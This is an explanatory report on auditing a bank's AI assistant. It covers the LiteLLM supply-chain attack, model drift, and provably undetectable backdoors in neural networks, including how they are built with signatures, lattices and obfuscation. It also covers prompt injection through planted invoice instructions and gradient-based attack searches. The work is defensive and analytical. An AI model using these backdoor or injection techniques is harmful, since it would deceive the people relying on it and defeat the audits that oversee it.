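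The ordinary software around a model changes too. The bank's assistant might contain LiteLLM, for example, a free package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Programmers usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of code.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an address that did not belong to LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026) reported that day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that the code in one version ran every time Python started. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software.

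Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Simon Willison's Weblog's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports a separate count of PyPI's data, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI runs the service, so its timeline probably deserves more weight, but downloads are a poor measure of victims because automated systems may download the same package many times. The figure in the title of OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) is best treated as rough because the summary is AI-generated.

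An auditor who read LiteLLM's public source code that day would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. Comparing the downloaded package with the source, as LiteLLM later did for its earlier releases, would have exposed the change. But an auditor who made that comparison in February would have checked a different version.

The bank might not know that it used LiteLLM, and a complete list of components would help it find out. According to the count on Willison's site, 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version restriction that would have kept the altered copies out. People discovered the attack partly by luck. According to Trend Micro, they noticed it because a bug in the malicious code made it start endless copies of itself and crash their machines.

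The auditor's claim about supplier documents could have remained true while thieves used a stolen database password to read the customer records directly, because the attack did not depend on the network's behaviour.

### When the model itself changes

A company that hosts a model can change how the assistant behaves without touching anything at the bank. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

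In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without knowing anything about primes. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not.

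Chen and colleagues revised the study and added 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and AIwire (2023) had reported these figures by 9 August. The June result supports the critics, because that version called about 99% of the numbers non-prime, and calling every number non-prime would score 50%. The March result looks better than guessing, but about two-thirds of the non-primes in the range Chen and colleagues used are even or end in 5, which makes them easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had left such numbers out of their test. So even the revised figures don't show that GPT-4 lost a real ability to recognise primes.

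A change in a model's behaviour matters to an auditor even if the model has lost no ability, and Chen and colleagues found many other changes. Some were improvements. One well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, drew direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Other changes could break software that relies on the model. GPT-4 followed an exact instruction about answer format 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, apparently because it had started capitalising its answers. If the bank's program looked for a lower-case "yes" before blocking a message, an update like this could stop it from blocking messages.

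Average scores can hide such changes. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. An assistant could therefore score about as well as before on a security test and still fail on an invoice that it used to handle safely.

### How long an audit result stays valid

There is no standard number of months for which an audit stays valid. A finding about code applies to the exact files the auditor examined, and a finding about a model's behaviour applies to the version and settings she tested. If the bank installed updates automatically, an audit completed on 23 March 2026 could have been out of date by the next morning.

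Findings about resistance to attack can become outdated even if the bank changes nothing, because attackers learn. A low attack success rate in July is good evidence only about the attacks known at the time. Dziemian and colleagues note that people have broken defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% by tailoring attacks to them. They plan to repeat their competition every quarter because a fixed set of attacks soon stops being a useful test.

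The auditor should therefore state which model version, packages, connectors and permissions her findings cover. A change to any of them means retesting whatever depends on it, and a new attack method means retesting the model even if nothing else has changed.

### Permissions, version pinning and logging

One reply is that the bank doesn't need to understand the model, because it can limit what the assistant is allowed to do, use only versions that somebody has checked, and record everything that happens. Much of ordinary computer security works this way, and the reply is largely correct for some claims.

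Permissions are the best part of the system to audit. Suppose the lookup tool returns only the date, amount and status of a payment. If the customer's account number appears nowhere else in the model's input, no invoice can make the assistant reveal it, because the model never receives it. The auditor can confirm this by reading ordinary code, and her conclusion holds for every possible invoice.

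Microsoft's FIDES system uses information-flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In information-flow control, software outside the model tracks where data came from and who may see it, and blocks any action that would break the rules. It can do this even when a planted instruction has misled the model.

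Zhu and colleagues expect strict permissions to be difficult in general, because nobody can say in advance which data and tools an open-ended request will need. This objection is strong for a general office assistant but weaker for the bank's assistant, which does one job. A more serious problem for the bank is that an attack may need only actions the assistant is supposed to take. In one of the competition's scenarios, a planted email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, both of which an assistant that sorts email has to be able to do.

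Pinning means naming the exact version of a component and refusing any other. It protected people who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version, but PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations took the latest one. PyPI also recommends recording a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. It also suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have avoided the altered LiteLLM packages, but it can hold up urgent security fixes unless the bank makes an exception for them.

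Pinning is much weaker for a hosted model. The bank can ask for a dated version, as Chen and colleagues did, but it cannot calculate a hash of weights on someone else's servers, so it has to trust the host to run that version. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept dated versions for only a few months. Ranjan Pal and colleagues write in Business Today that the parts of an AI system depend on each other in ways that no package list records, and they recommend pinning the whole combination of parts tested together. If the bank had to move to a new model, it would have a new combination to test, even if it kept its instructions fixed.

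Logging is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. LiteLLM published scripts that searched build logs for the two altered versions, so companies that had kept those logs could check whether they had installed one. A log of the assistant's work could likewise show which invoice it read before it revealed a record, but only after the leak. Dziemian and colleagues also consider agents' logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The employee who approves the reply might catch an obvious leak but would be less likely to notice an account number that looks like an invoice reference.

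These measures could let the auditor support a narrower claim than the bank's original one, for example that the assistant cannot reveal account numbers because it never receives them. That finding would hold as long as the bank left the relevant code and permissions alone, even if the host replaced the model. The measures would not let her promise that the assistant's reply describes the dispute accurately. An invoice could still lead the assistant to adopt Harlow's version of events, using only information it is allowed to see. To rule that out, she would need to know how the network responds to whatever a supplier might write.

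## Why do neither the weights nor tests show everything a network will do?

Suppose the company that hosts the bank's model gives the auditor all the weights and lets her run the model as often as she likes. She wants to know how it will respond to anything a supplier might write. She can study the weights or test the model on many documents, and she will learn something from both, but neither covers every possible document. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, even combining the two methods would not reveal a hidden behaviour in any practical amount of time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

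### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. If the text so far is "Harlow will refund the customer within 30", the calculation runs roughly like this:

1. The software looks up each token in a large table of weights and replaces it with a list of numbers, perhaps 4,096 of them. These numbers, and all the ones the network computes from them, are the activations.
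2. In the attention step, the network multiplies each token's list by three grids of weights to get three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "30" with the key of every token up to that point, and each comparison gives a score. The higher a token's score, the more of its value the network adds to the list for "30". This is how the word "refund" can influence what comes after "30".
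3. In the feed-forward step, the network multiplies each token's list by another grid of weights to get a longer list, perhaps 16,384 numbers. It passes these through a non-linear function that pushes most negative numbers to around zero, shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the token's list.
4. The network repeats the attention and feed-forward steps dozens of times, with different weights in each layer.
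5. It multiplies the last token's final list by one more grid of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

The same formula, called softmax, turns scores into shares in the attention step and into probabilities at the end:

share of item i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all items)

Three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get about 79%, 11% and 11% of the attention. The formula never gives a token exactly zero attention, so a hidden instruction in an invoice still has some influence on the result, even if the network has learned to give such instructions little attention.

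A transformer contains no line of code that stops it from treating a supplier's text as a command. The first grid of weights in a single feed-forward step has 4,096 × 16,384, or about 67 million, entries, and all of them are used to process every token of every text. A weight's contribution depends on the activation it multiplies, which depends on the text so far and on all the earlier layers. A weight of 0.013 therefore doesn't mean "ignore suppliers" or anything else by itself. If the model does tend to ignore suppliers' instructions, that tendency comes from a huge number of weights that also affect its other behavior.

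Even a weight's position in the file is arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle the 16,384 intermediate units of a feed-forward step, moving their weights along with them. The file would change, but the network would give the same output for every input.

An auditor may learn more from the activations, but individual activations seldom have a clear meaning, partly because of superposition. She could run the model on an invoice with and without a hidden instruction and see which activations change. If one of them always meant "a supplier is giving an order", she could watch it while the assistant works.

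### More features than dimensions

Here, a feature is a property of the text that affects the activations in a consistent way, such as being in German or mentioning a sum of money. A network can represent a feature as a direction. The further a token's list of numbers extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A list of 4,096 numbers allows only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but text has far more properties that help predict the next token. Superposition means storing more features than the list has numbers by letting their directions overlap.

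The simplest example has three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. The network can represent the features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−1/2, √3/2)

C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by the matching entries of that feature's arrow and adds up the products. Reading A when only A is present gives 1. But the same calculation with A's arrow and B's gives the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −1/2. If the features are present with strengths a, b and c, then

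reading of A = a − b/2 − c/2

so the reading picks up minus half of each of the other two.

| Features present (strength 1) | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A occurs alone, the network can discard the negative readings and get exactly the right answer. When A and B occur together, each seems half as strong as it is. When all three occur together, they cancel out, and the stored numbers are the same as if none were there.

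This arrangement works well if each feature is rare, because two of them seldom occur together. It also works better with more dimensions, because random directions then overlap less. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64 (64 is the square root of 4,096). In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks and found that they packed features together like this when the features were rare. The evidence for large language models is less direct.

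If the auditor sees a first number of −1/2 in the small example, she can't tell whether it comes from B or C. Tools such as sparse autoencoders try to separate overlapping features. Superposition may also make odd failures more likely. The readings are accurate on ordinary text because it seldom combines many unrelated features, but an attacker can write an invoice that does.

### What clean tests can prove

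The 10,000 clean invoices ruled out, with 95% confidence, a leak rate above about 0.03%. For any number n of independent clean tests, the same calculation gives the highest failure rate p that remains plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The auditor would need three million clean tests to get the limit below one in a million.

Some common problems weaken this result. If she notices only half of the leaks, the limit doubles to 6/n. If her 10,000 invoices all copy one supplier's template with different amounts, they aren't independent, and she has learned much less than the formula implies.

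If someone has planted a backdoor triggered by a phrase that no ordinary invoice contains, an auditor will never set it off with ordinary invoices, however many she tests.

She could try to guess the phrase. If it is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000^10 ≈ 10^47

possibilities. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^30 years. She also doesn't know that the trigger is ten tokens long, or even that it is a phrase. (In the MetaBackdoor experiments, it was the length of the input.)

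Even with this many possibilities, an auditor who has the weights may be able to find a trigger without trying every phrase. She can use the gradients to work out which small changes to an input would make a leak more likely, make those changes, and repeat. She may also not need the attacker's exact phrase, since several others may work as well. The important question is therefore whether someone can build a backdoor that no search can find, even one that uses the weights.

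### Provably hidden backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret method of slightly altering any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company then sells this service to applicants.

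Their definition compares two ways of training. Honest training produces a classifier h. The attacker's version produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input and find another one close to it that h′ classifies differently. A detector D is any program that examines a classifier and says whether it has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the difference

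| Pr[D says "backdoor" for h′] − Pr[D says "backdoor" for h] |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. So a detector that always raises the alarm doesn't count as a success, because it also raises the alarm for honest models.

Under black-box undetectability, D can only choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger because D gets the complete description of the model, including every weight.

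The black-box result works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker's answer replaces the classifier's. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

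Having the weights doesn't help an auditor find an input that triggers the backdoor, so following gradients fails too. She might still recognise the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

For the white-box result, they turned to a simpler kind of model called Random Fourier Features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

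Honest training draws the g's and b's at random, leaves them alone and adjusts only the w's. The attacker draws the g's from a slightly different distribution, in which the values bunch into narrow, evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. Because of the bands, adding the key to any input changes every g·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. And since

cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt)

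every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the classification.

Because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, the backdoor would remain even if the customer chose the training data, insisted on a particular training program and checked that the company ran it. Detecting the bands is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to use as the basis for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Their proof relies on the assumption that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

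These two models are very different from a transformer. Both have one hidden layer, and the relevant weights stay at their random starting values, whereas training changes a transformer's weights at every layer.

### Language models and deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any design, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates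 the circuit and converts it back into a network.

The attacker adds a switch to the program before the obfuscation. The switch contains a long number and passes part of each input through a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short string into a longer one that looks random. If the output matches the number, the program switches to the attacker's behaviour. The attacker makes the number by running the generator on a short string, which can then activate the switch. If the number were truly random instead, there would almost certainly be no string that activates the switch, so the program would behave exactly like an honest one and its obfuscated version would be indistinguishable from that of an honest program. No efficient test can tell the two kinds of number apart, so none can detect the backdoor.

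For a language model, the attacker also has to hide the code in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest, for example, a pattern of typing errors in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. They assume that a suitable method exists but do not build one, and they call their constructions purely theoretical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient to use, and that even the honest models in the comparison have to contain obfuscated circuits. The second objection matters more for an audit, because an auditor who received such a network couldn't tell whether it had a backdoor, but could see that it wasn't an ordinary transformer and ask the supplier why.

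Bogdanov and colleagues instead proved a result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a grid of random numbers that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Their backdoor also differs in its effect, because adding the secret key to any input gives a very different input that produces almost the same output, so an attacker could pass one thing off as another.

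No detector can reliably find this backdoor, however much computing power it has, because the weights of tampered and untampered models follow nearly the same distribution. When the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the gap between the distributions is about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the gap would be 0.1, and the best possible detector would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Pairs of inputs that collide in this way are easy to find only with the key. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find them without it, but they wouldn't prove tampering, because untampered networks of this type contain them too.

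| Result | Models it covers | What the detector may see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Reversing one-way functions |
| Altered cosine features (2022) | Random Fourier Features | Everything, including the training data | Lattice problems |
| Altered ReLU features (2022) | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Everything, including the training data | Sparse PCA |
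| Obfuscated switch (2024) | Any network that its developer obfuscates | Architecture and weights | Breaking the obfuscation and reversing one-way functions |
| Obfuscated switch in a language model (2024) | Language models that their developers obfuscate | Architecture and weights | The same, and a way to hide codes in text must exist |
| Altered random first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Architecture and weights | Nothing for hiding the backdoor, but lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

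None of these results covers the weights of an ordinary trained transformer. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), an earlier design gave transformer language models a backdoor that nobody could trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. The design did not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might be able to detect the backdoor.

### A working version

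The white-box construction existed only as mathematics for four years. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) then built it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python packages for numerical work. In their main test, with 64 inputs and 1,200 cosine units, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's decisions, and more than 99% after the researchers changed one setting. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

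This shows that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software, but it is weaker evidence about whether the backdoor can be detected. Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no difference. That suggests the tests seldom raise false alarms, but it doesn't show that they would catch a badly hidden backdoor. The researchers warn that their models, which had at most 128 inputs, may be too small for the lattice problem to be hard. They did not try a detector that chooses each query based on earlier results, or check whether the backdoor survives further training.

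Their figures also raise doubts about how much the attacker gains. Adding a random key reversed 48.9% of decisions, so someone without the real key could probably reverse most decisions after a few tries. Bogdanov and colleagues make the same criticism on theoretical grounds, noting that in the 2022 design an attacker without the key can do better than one who has it. There would therefore be little reason to plant the backdoor, even though it is undetectable, at least in a model that is already so easy to fool.

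Using the key may also expose the attacker. Every triggered input contains the same change, and Collins and colleagues suggest that this repetition could show up in the operator's logs. Anyone who obtained both the original and changed versions of an application could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." This is true of a detector meant to work on every classifier, whoever trained it. Some backdoors may still be easy to detect, just as some secret messages can be read even though unbreakable ciphers exist.

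The distinction matters most for poisoned data. The attacker in the theorems trains the model, or at least controls its random numbers, and can design the weights to leave no trace. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web can't control how the network stores the backdoor, and ordinary training isn't designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable," because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of poisoned examples. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims white-box undetectability for backdoors in already trained image classifiers, but also notes that poisoned data can leave recognisable traces in a network's activations.

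A trace that researchers found in one experiment may be missing in another, and no theorem guarantees that ordinary training always leaves one. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to learn how well scanners detect backdoors learned from poisoned data.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies in theory when backdoors can be detected. An attacker changes a function's behaviour on one trigger input and leaves it the same almost everywhere else, and a defender then tries to detect the trigger. Defence is possible because the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If a program can efficiently learn the function's class from examples, efficient defence is possible too. For small decision trees, defence is strictly easier than learning. For logical circuits in general, no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.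 A trained transformer is more complicated than a small decision tree but is not an arbitrary circuit built to deceive, and nobody has shown whether it can be defended efficiently.

How much the theorems should worry the bank depends on whom it distrusts. The company that trained the model, or an employee there, might have the kind of control that the theorems assume. The theorems are mostly irrelevant to the threat from a dishonest supplier, because a hidden instruction in an invoice can work on a model that has no backdoor.

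### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a bank could sometimes make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, with results that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results, so that u cancels out. If each of the three steps is right 85% of the time, all three are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. The program never receives the original question, so the method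 works even if the program would get that question wrong.

The 2024 method does the same for models whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, such as lying close to a linear function of the inputs. In the linear case, the defender chooses two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on those two, and uses the outputs to calculate what a linear function would give for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median result as the safe answer. An attacker who has corrupted the model's output for a particular input gains nothing, because the defender almost never runs the model on that input.

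Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works without assuming anything about how the model was made. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can confirm by testing a random sample, even though such testing is poor at finding rare triggers. The defence also takes less work than training a new model, because the number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs. However, the basic version multiplies the model's errors by a factor roughly proportional to the number of inputs, although a refined version reduces this.

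Their proofs apply when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Some credit scores might fit this description. But no known formula gives the right reply to Harlow from the assistant's replies to two other suppliers chosen at random, so the method can't yet protect the bank's assistant.

A cruder defence, which needs no formula, is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. This can mask a small trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence in 2022 and found that it works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change. According to the later work, an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs around a chosen one, so that averaging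 them gives the attacker's answer. For text, the closest equivalent is probably to have another model reword each invoice. That might destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording or typing errors, but it would not destroy one that depends on the invoice's meaning.

An auditor could also try to remove a backdoor by training the network further. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient-based training cannot change. The conversion keeps a backdoor from being trained away, but an auditor who tried to fine-tune the network would notice that no weight changed. The researchers left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

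The auditor could also ask for proof that the company trained the model correctly. Repeating a large training run exactly is difficult, but cryptographic methods can prove that a computer carried out a calculation as specified. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant a backdoor. The customer could supply them, or several independent parties could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. A more serious limit, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that the method suits a customer who knows exactly what training to order and only rents the computers. The bank's host chose the data and the training method itself, so a proof that it followed its own plan would not show whether the plan was honest.

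## What does transparency mean for security assurance?

To judge whether the host's training plan was honest, the bank's auditor needs facts that only the host has. People in her position usually call for more transparency, but transparency can mean several things. A host could be transparent in one way and still supply nothing relevant to the bank's claim about supplier documents.

Transparency here means giving facts, in a usable form, to someone who has to judge a system. What counts as usable depends on that person. A two-page summary of the training data may be enough for a journalist, but an auditor can't use it to test anything.

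### Four things called transparency

Public disclosure is information that anyone can read. The host might publish a description of its training data, the results of its security tests or even the weights.

Access for auditors means that a developer gives selected people information or permission to run tests, usually under a contract. It can include things the developer would never publish, such as failed tests.

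An explanation of an output is an account of why the model produced it. If the assistant gave Harlow a customer's account number, a good explanation would identify the sentence in the invoice that caused it to do so. The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the reasons language models give tend not to match how they produced their answers.

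A traceable record, or provenance, shows where the data and each version of the model came from and who changed them. It lets the auditor connect the model she tested with the model the bank uses.

The table shows how far each of these can support four common security claims.

| | Nobody tampered with the training data | The model resists planted instructions | Weights and user data are safe from theft | The model has no backdoor |
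|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Weak: outsiders can look for risky sources | Moderate: outsiders can repeat published tests on the same version | Weak: readers can rarely check a description of safeguards | Weak: anyone can search published weights, but may miss a backdoor |
| Access for auditors | Moderate: auditors can examine data and filters, but will probably miss rare poison | Strong for the attacks they try | Strong: they can inspect servers, permissions and logs | Moderate: they can search with better tools, but cannot rule one out |
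| Explanation of an output | Almost none | Weak: it may identify the passage behind one reply | Almost none | Almost none until the trigger appears |
| Traceable record | Strong for changes made after the record began | Indirect: it shows which version the tests covered | Moderate: access logs can show who copied a file | Indirect: it narrows down who could have planted one |

The claim about theft mostly concerns ordinary computers, so an auditor with access can check much of it by ordinary methods. The exception is a model that repeats private text it memorised in training. The claim about backdoors has the weakest support, and cryptographic results show that for some kinds of network no efficient test could strengthen that support much.

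Access and a record are more useful to the bank together than separately. The auditor can learn little from test results if she can't tell which version the bank is using, and even a perfect record of an untested model wouldn't show her how it responds to invoices.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Developers often refuse to disclose details, saying attackers would use them. Cryptographers have argued about this since 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The one named after him is that a system should not need to be secret, and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used."

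In modern encryption, anyone can read the method, and only the key is secret, a number of perhaps 40 to 80 digits. If a bank's key leaks, the bank generates another and keeps using the same system.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They grant that secrecy helps a little, because an attacker first has to work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so secrecy can leave the owner feeling safe while an attacker is already using the flaw. Publishing the flaw pressures the owner to fix it and teaches other engineers what to avoid.

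Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a common practice in computer security, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it only after allowing time for a repair. Many companies also pay outsiders to report flaws. The US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which every candidate must publish its full design for others to attack.

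Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, is a useful test for the bank's assistant. Keeping account numbers out of the model's input passes, because even if the bank published the code that keeps them out, an attacker still couldn't use an invoice to extract them. Training the model to ignore suppliers' instructions fails, because an attacker with the weights could use gradients to search for wording that overcomes the training.

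Keeping the weights secret makes that search harder, but perhaps not by much. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, came from researchers who developed them on open models first.

### When a flaw has no quick patch

The case for secrecy is stronger when nobody can fix a flaw soon after learning about it. Coordinated disclosure relies on a short delay being enough, as it was for LiteLLM, whose users could replace the altered package with a clean version. A developer who learns that a certain style of invoice defeats its model may have to retrain it, and as Casper and colleagues point out, training on the examples that failed can leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones. If the weights are public, the developer also can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

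Hall and colleagues mention this argument only briefly. The AI researcher Sam Marks, drawing on a comparison by Jeff Kaufman, has asked whether AI is more like biosecurity than computer security, because vulnerabilities are hard to fix in both AI and biosecurity. Someone who publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous can't count on everyone being protected 90 days later.

Hall and colleagues discuss two other ways in which AI differs from the systems that Kerckhoffs's principle was made for. First, computer security normally separates a system's design, which can be public, from the private data it handles. A model's training data is part of both, because it helps determine how the model behaves. Releasing part of the weights, or even just letting people query the model, can expose private training text. Second, if a developer publishes the formula its filter uses to rate web pages, people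 will write pages that score well, including people who want to poison the training data. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this second problem in security research, although spam filters have arguably had it for decades.

Their own case study could support either side. Companies and governments once published sensitive records after removing people's names, assuming this made the records anonymous. Experts expressed doubts, but practice changed only after researchers publicly identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Public attacks therefore exposed a mistake that private warnings had not, but nobody could take back the data already published.

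Hall and colleagues also rely on their profession's experience, much of which they call folklore, rather than on measurements of how often attackers succeed with and without disclosure. Their argument about many people finding flaws applies only partly to AI, because people who have a model's weights still have to find flaws mainly by testing, whereas programmers can read published source code. The prompt injection competition showed that testing by many people does work.

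If a weakness is hard to patch, it seems to me reasonable to withhold working attacks for longer, but not to hide that the weakness exists. The bank can act on a warning even when the host has no fix, for example by stopping the assistant from opening web pages. The host can also share the details privately with auditors, which avoids much of the dispute about publication.

### What each kind of access allows

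Casper and colleagues released their paper in January 2024 and presented it that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They sort auditing techniques by the access each one needs. Besides black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, they describe grey-box access, in which auditors can see some of a model's internal workings. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any white-box technique through the developer's systems but can't copy the weights.

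| Access | Techniques it allows | What the bank's auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, handwritten attacks, attacks developed on another model, automated searches that need no gradients | Send invoices with planted instructions and count the leaks |
| Grey-box | All of these, and searches guided by the model's output probabilities | See that a new wording makes a leak more likely, even if no leak occurs |
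| De facto white-box | All of these, and gradient-based attacks, attacks on activations, interpretability and fine-tuning | Calculate which changes to an invoice would make a leak more likely |
| White-box | The same techniques, and copying the weights | Do the same work on her own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Reviews of methods and data, tests that complement the developer's own, use of its source code | Find out which planted instructions the developer trained against, and try different ones |

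Even the small step from black-box to grey-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose an invoice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the assistant write a particular sentence that contains an account number. If the auditor could see only inputs and outputs, she would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that sentence. But the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the host's interface returns those probabilities for any text she supplies, she can calculate that sentence's probability in one run. She would still have to consider every other sentence that could reveal the number.

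Gradients help her find a dangerous invoice in the first place. They are awkward to use on text because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Attack programs therefore use gradients to shortlist promising replacement tokens, try them and keep whichever works best. Casper and colleagues note that this often produces gibberish that a human tester would never think of.

A latent space attack avoids the problem by directly changing the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Those numbers can change by any amount, so the search is easier. If no moderate change causes a leak, that is stronger evidence of security than failing to find an invoice that causes one. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because there may be no invoice that would produce those activations.

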